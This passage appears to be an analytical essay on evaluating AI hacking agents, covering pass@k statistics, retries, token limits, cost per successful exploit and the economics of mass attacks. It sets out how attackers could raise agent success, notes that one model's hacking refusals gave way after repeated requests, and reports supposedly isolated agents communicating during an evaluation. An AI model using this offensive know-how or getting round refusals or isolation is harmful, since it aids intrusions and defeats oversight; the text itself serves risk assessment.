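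There is a good argument for counting a model as capable after one success. An attacker who develops a working exploit for a browser can reuse it against everyone who runs that version, so even a method that succeeds once in 50 tries could cause widespread harm. The argument is weaker for an attack on one company's network, because the attacker has to redo most of the work for the next company.

Irregular reports more modest results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, where the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's findings, because the tests used different targets and OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents at once. Together, the findings show how much a judgement that a model "can" do something depends on how hard the evaluator tries.

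Anthropic's framework has two tiers of hacking risk. In Tier 1, a model gives useful help with known techniques but still needs people for large operations. In Tier 2, it runs whole operations by itself, develops new methods of attack and adapts to stay inside a network. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, despite the model's 98% success rate on Firefox, because it had not seen new methods of attack. Neither company's definition specifies how many successes, in how many runs, would show that a model has reached the threshold.

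### What a few runs can show

Evaluators often make only five or ten runs at a long task. If three of ten succeed, the best estimate of the success rate is 30%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty, runs from about 11% to 60%. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success would need 4 runs at a 60% success rate and 26 at 11%.

Ten failures in ten runs are even easier to misread, because they are consistent with true success rates up to about 26%. An agent with a 26% rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. An agent with a 1% rate would fail the first ten runs 90% of the time, yet would probably succeed at least once in a few hundred. To rule out a 1% rate with the usual 95% confidence, an evaluator would need 299 failures in a row. As a rule of thumb, n failures in n runs rule out rates above 3/n at that confidence.

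A perfect score likewise doesn't prove that a model will always succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs on Zero Energy, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that about 5% of the time.

Small samples also make models hard to rank. Epoch AI notes that Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, an AISI range, in 3 of 10 attempts and that every other model scored 0 of 10. If Mythos Preview and one of the other models were equally good and had three successes in their 20 combined attempts, Mythos Preview would get all three about one time in ten. Luck is a less likely explanation for its lead over the whole group, since several other models scored zero, but its lead over any particular model remains uncertain.

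Running each task more times reduces uncertainty only about the tasks in the test. HPTSA's 42% is about six of 14 flaws. Zhu and colleagues chose flaws that they could reproduce and that gave a clear sign of success, so the 14 were not a random sample of web flaws. Even if they had been, the same calculation would give a range of roughly 21% to 67% for web flaws in general, however many runs each one got.

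### Does pass@k overstate or understate the danger?

One criticism of pass@k is that it counts successes an attacker could not obtain in practice, because a target that can't be reset may not allow k attempts. In Irregular's tests of evasion, Astra succeeded in 52% of runs. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 89%, but an intruder may not get three attempts once defenders have caught it.

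The attacker must also know which attempt worked. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters using an improved version of Codex, which solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts and tests to identify a correct answer, it solved 77.5%. When the researchers instead picked the answer in which the model had the most confidence, without using the tests, it solved only 44.5%, which removed about five-sixths of the gain from repetition.

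Supporters of pass@k reply that attackers can often recognise a successful break-in at once and can practise on a private copy of the software. These arguments are strong for developing exploits but much weaker for moving through a monitored network, where a k of one or two would be more realistic than ten.

The opposite criticism is that pass@k understates the danger because it treats every run as a fresh start. A real attacker can revise the agent's instructions between runs or train the model on its successes, as Wei and colleagues did. Attackers can also choose settings that suit repeated attempts. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best with low randomness when it had a single attempt, but with much higher randomness when it had 100, because its answers varied more. An evaluator who extrapolates from the success rate at the low setting would underestimate an attacker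 who uses the higher one.

The evaluator's budget usually determines k, so a low score at k = 5 is not an upper bound on what an attacker with money for hundreds of runs could achieve.

But tests often favor the model in other ways. Anthropic and OpenAI turn safeguards off for their main tests of hacking ability, and ExploitBench supplies a description of each flaw and the patch that fixes it. Learning between attempts may also help little when the model can't tell why it failed. Anthropic's automatic prompts to keep going, a very simple form of persistence, raised Mythos 5.1's average on ExploitBench only from 11.80 levels to 12.61. These conditions could offset the effect of a small k, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

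Evaluators could avoid much of the dispute by publishing the number of runs and successes for every task. Readers could then calculate pass@k for the number of attempts their situation allows, up to the number of runs made. They could also see whether failures were spread evenly or concentrated on a few tasks. Evaluators could also report the expected cost per success, which requires no choice of k.

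## What do tests show when agents get more attempts?

Most tests fix the number of attempts in advance, so they measure an agent's success at only that number. Wei and colleagues varied the number. They asked how much an attacker with a small computing budget could improve a hacking agent without a stronger model, outside information or human help.

The researchers took an existing agent program for capture-the-flag tasks, removed its option to give up, and ran it with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a coding model that anyone can download. They tested it on InterCode CTF, a set of tasks from a competition for high-school students; 200 tasks from a university competition (NYU CTF); and the 40 tasks of Cybench, which come from four other competitions. By default, the agent made 12 runs at each task, with up to 20 rounds per run. The researchers calculated pass@k for every k from 1 to 10 and also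 tried limits between 10 and 30 rounds.

More runs and more rounds both raised the success rate, but each additional run or round helped less than the one before. The record of a long run could also become too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

Wei and colleagues ran their main comparison on 36 InterCode tasks that they had held back for testing. With one run per task, the agent solved 58% of them on average. Eight hours of computing on an H100, a data-centre chip, cost less than $36 and raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, which works out to more than 81% of tasks solved.

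Part of this gain arises because the improved score counts a task as solved if any of several tries succeeds, while the baseline allows only one. If all the tasks had been equally hard, two independent runs at each would have reached 82%. The improvement is also only about nine extra tasks, on a test written for teenagers and with a model that is now very old, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The experiment is still useful because it compares several ways for an attacker to use the same small budget.

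### Learning from the last failure

Letting the agent learn between runs was the best use of the budget. After each failure, the model read the record of the run and its own earlier revisions, then rewrote the task instructions for the next run. Each rewrite needed only one extra request to the model. On InterCode, the agent solved more tasks this way than with the same number of independent runs.

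This comparison is less precise than the others. Chen and colleagues' estimator averages over every possible choice of five runs from twelve, which requires the runs to be interchangeable. When each run depends on the one before, the order matters, so Wei and colleagues could only count whether the agent had solved a task by its kth try. With 36 tasks, one lucky success raises the score by almost three percentage points.

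The reason for the improvement is also unclear. The revised instructions may have passed on information, such as which approach had already failed. But new instructions also make the next run start differently, and variety alone makes repeated attempts more useful. Testing randomly reworded instructions could separate these explanations.

McFadyen and colleagues studied a simpler kind of learning, in which a model submits an answer, receives feedback only on whether it is right, and tries again within the same run. They compared this with runs without feedback. On the exam questions of Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On the command-line tasks of TerminalBench, the gains were 12.4 and 8.4 points, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

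A likely explanation is that an agent working at a command line already gets plenty of feedback. It gets error messages and can check whether a program works, whereas a model answering an exam question has nothing to check its answer against. Hacking tasks are more like the command-line tasks, so telling a hacking agent only that its last run failed may add little. Explaining why the run failed could add more, and the revised instructions in Wei and colleagues' experiment could contain such an explanation. McFadyen and colleagues couldn't test this on hacking tasks because all their hacking runs included feedback.

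### Training on past successes

An attacker can also improve the agent before the attack. Wei and colleagues ran their agent once on each of 54 practice tasks from InterCode, then trained the model on the records of its 33 successes, going through them five times. The trained model beat the original on the test tasks at every value of k.

Ten training passes instead raised the model's success rate with one attempt on the practice tasks, but with many attempts the model fell behind on both the practice and test tasks. The heavier training had made its runs more alike, so a second attempt was more likely to repeat the first.

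Training can raise a model's average success rate on single runs while lowering its chance of succeeding at least once in several runs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model succeeds in 50% of runs on one task and 20% on another. Its average success rate is 35%, and with ten runs at each task, its average chance of at least one success is 95%. Training then raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 1%. The average for one run rises to about 46%, but the average chance with ten runs falls to 55%. The model has become more reliable on the first task but has almost stopped trying the approach that sometimes solved the second.

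In this example, an attacker with one chance at a live target would prefer the trained model, while an attacker who can retry freely would prefer the original.

Wei and colleagues also had the model redesign the agent's workflow, the sequence in which it plans, reasons and uses tools. Some new workflows beat the original with one attempt. But scores varied widely between redesigns, and the researchers reported the best average, which probably includes some luck.

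Training and redesign both use computing power before the attack begins. Wei and colleagues concluded that, within a budget of eight chip-hours, the greater risk comes from what an attacker can do during the attack, such as retrying and revising instructions. Those methods mostly need an environment that can be reset. If a target allows only one attempt, the attacker has to rely on preparation, where the gains were smaller.

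### Longer runs or more runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built cyber ranges that test agents on much longer attacks. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on both ranges, with different token budgets.

On The Last Ones, each tenfold increase in the token budget added a similar number of steps, and the study found no sign of levelling off up to 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model in the study, averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. With 100 million it averaged 16, according to AISI's April 2026 evaluation. The operator could get this improvement without special skill by raising the token limit. Cooling Tower was much harder, and the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of its 7 steps.

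A low limit can make an agent look unreliable when it has merely run out of room. AISI gave GPT-5.5 six hacking tasks that would each take a human expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the model solved five of them every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth every time as well. Someone who saw only the limited runs might have recommended retrying the sixth task, but a longer run made retries unnecessary. (AISI's joint study with Irregular also found that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do, as AISI's summary notes.)

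McFadyen and colleagues checked whether models were still improving when they reached the token limit. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview had levelled off.

These two models probably stopped improving for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low average, which suggests that it reached steps it couldn't do. Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average. It had finished the attack in some runs, where more tokens couldn't help, and had stalled in others. An attacker with such a model may do better to spend money on a new run than on extending a stalled one, since the model has finished the attack in other runs.

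Many very short runs can't replace a long one. McFadyen and colleagues found that on TerminalBench, ten runs sharing a budget began to outperform a single long run only once the total reached between 5 and 10 million tokens, or at least half a million per run. With smaller budgets, each run ended too early. A 32-step attack needs far more than half a million tokens per run, so splitting the budget would probably start to help only at a much higher total.

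### Steps completed and attacks completed

The average number of steps and the number of complete attacks can give different impressions of the same runs. The table shows both for The Last Ones, at 100 million tokens per run. The figures for Kimi K3 and the strongest American models come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. The first count for GPT-5.5 comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and its average comes from The Decoder, a technology news site.

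| Model | Average steps out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first count | about 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Strongest US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best |

Kimi K3 averaged one step more than Opus 4.6, but only Kimi K3 ever finished, in one of its ten runs. Its other nine runs must have averaged about 15 steps, slightly fewer than Opus 4.6, so a typical Kimi K3 run was no better and its lead in the table comes from the run that finished. That run matters most to an attacker who can retry, but it is weak evidence that Kimi K3 is generally the stronger model.

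The average is more useful for comparing models that never finish, because they all have zero complete attacks. But it counts every step equally, although some take longer than others. The best single run in AISI's original study completed 22 of the 32 steps, but the institute estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. It has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours.

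An unfinished run may also do damage. An intruder who controls half the machines on a network might find customer records on them and not need the rest. Counting only complete attacks would miss this, so the better measure depends on what the attacker wants.

In AISI's later results, GPT-5.5 went from 2 complete attacks in 10 attempts to 3 in 10, which is no evidence of improvement. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed 6 in 10, up from 3 in 10 for the older version. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would still come out at least three ahead about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished the Cooling Tower range in 3 of 10 attempts. The older version had failed to complete that range in April, getting stuck in the office network before it reached the industrial machinery. Together, these results make a real improvement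 more likely.

If an agent completes an attack in 60% of its runs, four independent runs give about a 97% chance of at least one complete attack. At a 70% success rate, three runs give about the same chance.

### Models released since May 2026

Newer models have changed which tasks are worth retrying. McFadyen and colleagues distinguished between reaching more tasks, which means solving them in at least two of five runs, and solving the tasks within reach more consistently. Newer models did both on the capture-the-flag tasks, with the largest gains on the harder ones. Tasks that once needed several attempts now need one, and some that were once out of reach can now be solved in several attempts.

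GPT-6 Astra's results fit this pattern. Irregular reports that Astra averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed every attempt at one of the ten scenarios, so its average on the other nine was about 66%. Retrying would help on many of those nine, but there is no evidence from Irregular's runs that it would help on the tenth.

Irregular also tested both models on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

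| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well at all three lower levels, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty were a poor guide to which tasks would be hard for Sol. An attacker choosing targets for an unreliable agent might be no better at predicting where retries will succeed.

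No model had partial success on Zero Energy, the AISI range that both Astra models always solved and Sol never did. Among these three models, only switching to a newer one changed the outcome, and the results give no evidence that more attempts would have helped Sol. A model released between them might have succeeded occasionally, as Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones in April. But if capabilities keep jumping this far between releases, there may be only a short period when the best models can breach a given network but need several attempts. That period would last longer for attackers who depend on free or cheap models.

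In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) found much lower success rates on a more varied set of targets. The tasks covered 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines in total. Six AI systems made three independent runs each. The best, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex agent program, solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. Results differed noticeably from run to run, and the agents often overlooked hidden parts of the web applications.

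GPT-5.5 had already completed The Last Ones by then, so a successful attack on one network was a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere. The web tasks were also harder in one important way, because the agent received only an address and had to find the web application's flaws itself, whereas AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has gained access to the network.

Users can also get around a model's occasional refusals by asking again, so refusals that depend on chance give little protection. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined hacking tasks, mainly those that involved working out how a program functions, but agreed after a few repeated requests.

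### Agents that share what they find

Agents that run independently waste much of what they learn. If one of twenty agents finds a working password and then fails at the next step, the other nineteen still have to find the password themselves. Agents that share findings can avoid this repeated work.

Suppose an attack has two stages, and an agent has a 10% chance of completing each. A whole run succeeds 1% of the time, so twenty independent agents have an 18% chance that at least one succeeds. If all twenty can instead start on the second stage as soon as one completes the first, the chance of getting through each stage is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, and the chance of completing both is 77%. Agents that share progress this way do up to twice as much work, but even forty independent agents would have only a 33% chance.

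Sharing helps here because a failure at the second stage no longer wastes the work done in the first, just as when one agent retries single steps. Both require earlier progress to remain usable. A password or the location of a flaw may work for every agent, but control of a machine in one agent's private copy of the network doesn't help an agent in another copy.

The published evidence is indirect. HPTSA, the team of agents that Zhu and colleagues built, succeeded 18% of the time with one attempt. Going by the ratios they reported, a single GPT-4 agent succeeded about 4% of the time with one attempt and 21% with five. One run of the team therefore succeeded nearly as often as five independent runs of the single agent. But a team run costs more because it involves several agents, and the specialists had instructions suited to particular kinds of flaw, so the comparison doesn't show how much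 of the advantage came from sharing information.

Liu and colleagues gave agents hints, such as which pages of a web application had flaws and what type they were. With more concrete hints, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% inside the networks. These results give a rough idea of how much an agent could gain from another agent's findings, though the hints were always correct and an agent's findings may not be.

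The main disadvantage of sharing is that false findings can spread. If one agent reports a promising flaw that doesn't exist, the others may use their runs pursuing it. Sharing can also make the agents more alike, much as heavy training did in Wei and colleagues' experiment. If the agents quickly agree on one approach, they lose the variety that made twenty attempts better than one.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes attacks by a team of agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. In the better of two sessions on a simulated company network, the team took full control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered, in 4 hours 11 minutes. This shows that a team can do well, but without a comparison with independent agents, it doesn't show whether sharing findings helps. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short parallel ones, but the parallel runs never communicated, so their comparison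 doesn't show this either. To measure the effect of sharing, researchers would need to give two groups the same model, budget and target, and let only one group exchange findings.

Agents may share information even when nobody has arranged it. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated during a cybersecurity evaluation.

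### Absent defenders and fresh copies

In most of these tests, no one tries to stop the agent. AISI evaluated Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on networks without active defenders or defensive tools, and the tests did not penalize the agents for actions that would have set off an alarm. CAISI adds that The Last Ones was deliberately built with a path to the goal. A 60% success rate on such a network is an estimate of an agent's chances against a small company with neglected security whose network it has already entered, and a poor estimate of its chances against a bank.

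Better attack skills don't necessarily make an agent harder to catch. On Irregular's evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, although Astra's average on the long attack scenarios was more than double Sol's. If the same holds on real networks, a test without defenders will overstate how much more dangerous a new model is to a company that monitors its network closely.

Some ranges include defences. Liu and colleagues placed decoy machines and protective software in some of their networks. The agents altered their attack code to get past some of the protective software, but they also set off decoys and left other warning signs. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* uses a second AI agent as a defender.

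Liu and colleagues restored the network after each run, even when it had defences, so a decoy that raised the alarm in one run had no effect on the next. Such tests probably overstate how much retrying helps against a company that notices the first attempt.

Starting each run on a fresh copy of the network can also understate the value of retrying. Kimi K3 stopped partway in nine of its ten runs at The Last Ones, and each time the next run had to start at step 1. On a live network where nobody noticed the intrusion, an attacker might keep the stolen passwords and control of the compromised machines, and start the next run at step 15. Researchers could measure which effect is stronger by doing several runs in a row on the same network, with a defender present and no resets.

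## What does one success cost, failures included?

The expected cost per success is the total cost of all runs, failures included, divided by the number of successes. Since a success takes 1/p runs on average, an average cost of c per run gives

expected cost per success = c / p

Irregular calculated the cost per success, including failed attempts, for a leading model of the time on two of its own challenges. One required the agent to exploit software that misused a cryptographic scheme. The other required it to move between machines on a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

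| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The model succeeded more than twice as often on the network challenge, but each success there cost over four times as much. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when there is a small chance of success at a manageable cost, though this applies mainly to attacks aimed at many targets.

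These figures are less exact than they look because successes are rare. Irregular gives no run counts, but one success in 24 runs would give about the reported rate of 4.16%. In that case, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.7% to 20%, and the expected cost per success could be from $200 to $5,400.

If a model never solves a task, its cost per success is undefined, but the amount spent still matters. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that the evaluator abandoned after $2. If all n runs fail, success rates above about 3/n are ruled out, so the expected cost per success is at least about a third of the money spent. This suggests that a success would cost at least $3,300 on the first task, but only that it would cost more than 67 cents on the second.

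### Budgeting for bad luck

An attacker who spends the expected cost may still get no successes. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 175 runs, or $667, on the cryptography challenge and 71 runs, or about $2,850, on the network challenge. Both budgets are about three times the expected cost. Most attackers would spend less than the full budget, because they would stop at the first success.

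Luck matters less to someone who wants many successes. The total cost of 100 successes at an expected $224 each would typically fall within about 10% of $22,400, if the runs are independent and the estimated success rate is right.

### Why failures cost more than successes

A successful run stops when the agent reaches the goal, while a failed one often continues until it hits the limit. On the network challenge, the average failed run must have cost about $42, nearly six times as much as the average successful one. All but about $7 of the $965 per success was spent on 23 failed runs.

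The limit on each run therefore greatly affects the cost per success. Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds per run on the network challenge and 100 on the cryptography challenge, which partly explains the difference in cost. If every successful run on the network challenge cost less than $10, a $10 limit would have kept all the successes and brought the expected cost per success below $240. But the successful runs' average of $7.15 could include an occasional much longer run that a $10 limit would have cut off.

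Some failures are cheap because the agent gives up early. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched open-source software for unknown flaws. Each agent focused on one file and could stop by reporting that it had found nothing. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total, or less than about $20 each on average.

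The expected cost per success depends on what the attacker counts as a success. The run that found the most serious OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. For an attacker who wanted only that flaw, the price was therefore that of all thousand runs, close to $20,000. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings, and an attacker who could use them all would have paid a few hundred dollars for each.

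### How long should each run be?

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a joint study with Irregular of agents given much higher limits. The two organisations tested models released before and during November 2025 on their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of the agent's loop. AISI's agent program condensed earlier history to keep long runs within the model's context window, and Irregular's did something similar.

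Higher token limits raised success rates for both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate AISI measured.

Even these long runs were fairly cheap. Those with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Irregular's 1,000-turn runs averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few of the hardest approached $100.

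AISI says its samples were too small for precise success rates, and that it could not tell exactly how much of the gain came from the agent program rather than the model. It also cites METR results suggesting that the pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

On difficult challenges, the cost per success first fell and then rose as the limit grew. With a very low limit, almost every run ends before it can succeed, so the attacker pays for many runs but gets few successes. A higher limit lets the promising runs finish. Beyond some point, in most of the runs still going, the agent has already made a fatal mistake, followed a dead end or reached a problem the model can't solve, and a higher limit only makes those failures more expensive.

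AISI illustrates the importance of token limits with a model that succeeds in 5% of runs with 2 million tokens and might succeed in 30% with 50 million. Suppose that each doubling of the limit between those two points raises the success rate by the same number of percentage points, and that every failed run uses its full limit.

| Token limit per run | Success rate | Average tokens used per run | Tokens per success |
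|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 2.0 million | 39 million |
| 3 million | 8% | 2.9 million | 36 million |
| 10 million | 17% | 8.9 million | 51 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 39 million | 129 million |

Counting failed attempts, the agent uses the fewest tokens per success when each attempt is limited to about 3 million tokens, even though more than nine in ten attempts then fail. With a limit of 50 million, it succeeds almost four times as often but uses 3.6 times as many tokens per success.

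Raising the token limit lowers the average number of tokens per success only while each additional success takes fewer tokens than the average so far. In the example, letting runs continue just past 10 million tokens takes about 106 million tokens per additional success. Starting new 3-million-token runs takes 36 million per success, provided they are on new tasks from the same mix.

This favors short runs for an attacker with many targets, but an attacker with a single target may need long ones. If the target resembles the 8% of AISI's tasks that agents solved only after 10 million tokens, shorter runs will probably keep failing, however many the attacker tries.

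Testing at a single generous limit can also make a model's successes look more expensive than they need to be. AISI therefore recommends calculating the cost per success at several limits and looking for the lowest.

### What other tests cost

Evaluators can often estimate the effect of a lower spending limit without new runs, by checking which successes cost less than that limit. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) did this for Cybench in *Beyond Success Rate*. They ran each model three times on each of 39 tasks, usually with a limit of $2.10 per run, and then calculated what the results would have been with a limit of $0.80.

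For DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap model with downloadable weights, the higher limit raised the number of successful runs from 89 (76%) to 101 (86%) and the total cost from $30.43 to $48.88. The average cost per success rose from $0.34 to $0.48, but the 12 additional successes cost $1.54 each. Restarting the failed runs with a limit of $0.80 would have been cheaper if more than about half of the new runs had succeeded. The model had just failed at those tasks, so a success rate that high was far from certain.

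(The study gives costs of $1.03 and $1.45 per solved task. These are three times as high because Kassianik and colleagues divide the cost of all three runs by the average number of tasks solved in one.)

By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 cost about $0.39 per success and Claude Opus 4.8 about $1.06. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest at $0.14, but only because it refused to continue in 106 of its 117 runs, and those runs cost almost nothing. It succeeded in the other 11. A model can therefore have a low cost per success while solving very little, so readers need the success rate as well.

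Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten laboratory websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real case. Three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) solved the same nine. The expected cost per success was under $1 for six of them and between $1 and $10 for the other three. On those three, the models succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs, and each run cost around $2.

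Repeating inexpensive runs did not solve the tenth challenge. The agent had to search the public history of a code-sharing site for leaked credentials, but in every run it attacked the target website directly. More runs would help only if the agent eventually tried searching that history.

Wiz Research and Irregular also pointed the agents at the whole domain that hosted the challenges, without saying where to look. Each success then cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, and the agents no longer solved all nine challenges. The agents jumped between sites and tested superficial problems, whereas a human tester narrowed the search after finding promising signs.

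*The $3 Exploit* (2026), a press release from Quantro Security, which sells security products, reports similar prices. The company's agents tried to build working exploits for 3,029 publicly known flaws and succeeded for 2,183 (72%). The median cost was $2.83 and the median time was 11 minutes.

That median covers only the exploits that worked, so it is not the expected cost per success. Quantro Security does not say what its agents spent on the 846 flaws they failed to exploit. Each dollar of average spending per failure would add about 39 cents to the cost per success, so failures averaging $10 would add almost $4. The median also doesn't reflect how expensive the costliest exploits were. Even after accounting for both, building an exploit for a known flaw may well cost less than $20, but the attacker still has to find a system with that flaw and get the exploit to work there.

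### When does an attack pay?

An attack makes money on average if

p × V > c

where V is the average value of a success and c is again the average cost of a run. Dividing both sides by p gives V > c/p, so an attack pays when a success is worth more than the expected cost per success.

The web challenges seem to pass this test easily. Companies paid rewards of $2,000 to $27,500 for the real flaws that inspired the challenges, while the costs were no more than $10. But every laboratory site was known to contain a flaw. Suppose only one real site in a thousand has such a flaw, the agent finds it half the time, and each run costs $2. Each success would then cost $4,000 on average, more than some of the rewards.

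In a 2025 project with Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested the condition on a large set of real smart contracts. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain, a public record of transactions. Often anyone can read a contract's code and see how much money it holds, and a flaw can let an attacker take that money directly. The researchers ran every attack on a simulated copy of the blockchain, so nobody lost any money.

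The researchers started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on the blockchain Binance Smart Chain over six months in 2025. They kept only token contracts with published code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available for trading. This left 2,849 contracts, none with a known flaw. GPT-5 then tried once to exploit each one.

| Result | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total cost of 2,849 runs | $3,476 |
| Average cost per run | $1.22 |
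| Contracts exploited | 2 |
| Total simulated revenue | $3,694 |
| Cost per exploited contract | $1,738 |
| Revenue per exploited contract | $1,847 |
| Profit per exploited contract | $109 |

The success rate was 0.07%, or one in about 1,400. Multiplying this by the average revenue of $1,847 gives an expected return of $1.30 per run, slightly more than the $1.22 cost. The attack made a total profit of $218.

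That profit is very fragile because it depends on only two successes. One exploit was worth about $2,500, and either one alone would have left the attacker with a loss. If a set of contracts like this one yields two successes on average, a repeat would find fewer than two about 41% of the time. Timing also matters, since the $2,500 exploit would have been worth nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when there was more money to take.

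The same study's much larger and better-known figure comes from a test in which three models together exploited contracts worth up to $4.6 million in simulated funds. Real attackers had already robbed these contracts, so the models didn't have to search through thousands of sound ones. Xiao and colleagues note that this kind of test can't show whether an attack would be profitable. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the total, so an attacker's average return may depend on finding a few exceptionally valuable targets.

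Choosing targets well could improve the profit faster than a better model would. If an attacker could have ruled out half of the 2,849 contracts without losing either success, the cost would have fallen to $1,738 and the profit would have risen from $218 to $1,956. Xiao and colleagues suggest that attackers could use code patterns and deployment history to decide which contracts to skip. They also found that an exploit's value depended mainly on how much money the contract held rather than on the complexity of its code, and an attacker can look up that amount before paying for a run.

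Contract owners can use the same agents defensively. An attacker in this study had to pay for about 1,400 runs to find one vulnerable contract, but an owner has to check only their own contract, at about $1.22 a run. An owner with a lot of money at stake could afford many runs before deploying.

### Mass attacks must pay on average

Florêncio and Herley made a similar argument about the economics of computer crime in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), before hacking agents existed. They asked why most internet users escape harm each year even though many have poor security. If attackers always exploited the weakest point, far more people would be victims.

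They answered that someone who attacks a whole population must make a profit across all the attempts, including the failures, so an attack that looks easy against one chosen victim can still lose money on a large scale. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally help an attacker guess that person's bank password, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the few accounts it opened would be worth.

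Herley's later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* distinguishes attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people targeted. Sending a fraudulent email to twice as many people costs hardly any more, so the attack can be profitable even if almost everyone ignores it. When an attacker researches each victim separately, doubling the number of victims roughly doubles the cost, so the attacker has to find the profitable ones cheaply.

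Profitable targets get much harder to find as they become rarer. Suppose one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* shows that the attacker must then find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest.

This argument still holds for hacking agents, but the costs are different. Agents can do research that once took a person hours, so finding the dog's name might now cost a few cents. The total cost still grows with the number of targets, because each target needs its own run. At $1.22 each, a million runs would cost $1.22 million.

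Some victims are worth too little to attack even at that price. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* cites a market in which criminals paid $100 to $180 for access to a thousand infected computers, or 10 to 18 cents per computer. Those prices are more than a decade old, but if access to an ordinary home computer still sold for so little, a $1.22 run would lose money even if it succeeded every time. Many small businesses are worth far more to an attacker, so falling costs are likely to make them worth attacking one by one well before home users.

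Smart contracts are unusually good targets for an attacker because their value is public and a successful exploit pays out directly. GPT-5 still barely broke even attacking them. This supports Florêncio and Herley's argument, though a slightly better model or choice of targets would have made the attack clearly profitable.

The argument applies only to attackers who want to make money from many victims. A state that wants one ministry's files, or a vandal who wants attention, can accept a financial loss. A criminal with one very valuable target can also ignore the average return per victim, as long as that target is worth more than the expected cost of getting in.

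### What token prices leave out

Most of these figures include only what the model's provider charges for reading and writing text, not an attacker's other expenses. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reports roughly $50 per break-in for a real criminal campaign, which also covers only those charges.

- Someone has to build the agent and adapt it to the targets. Wiz Research and Irregular exclude this work from their costs, along with payments to any people who help during the attack. A skilled group can spread the work over many attacks, while a beginner who can't reproduce the evaluators' agent may need more runs for each success.
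- Runs need computers and network connections. Kassianik and colleagues leave out the cost of the infrastructure on which they ran their tests.
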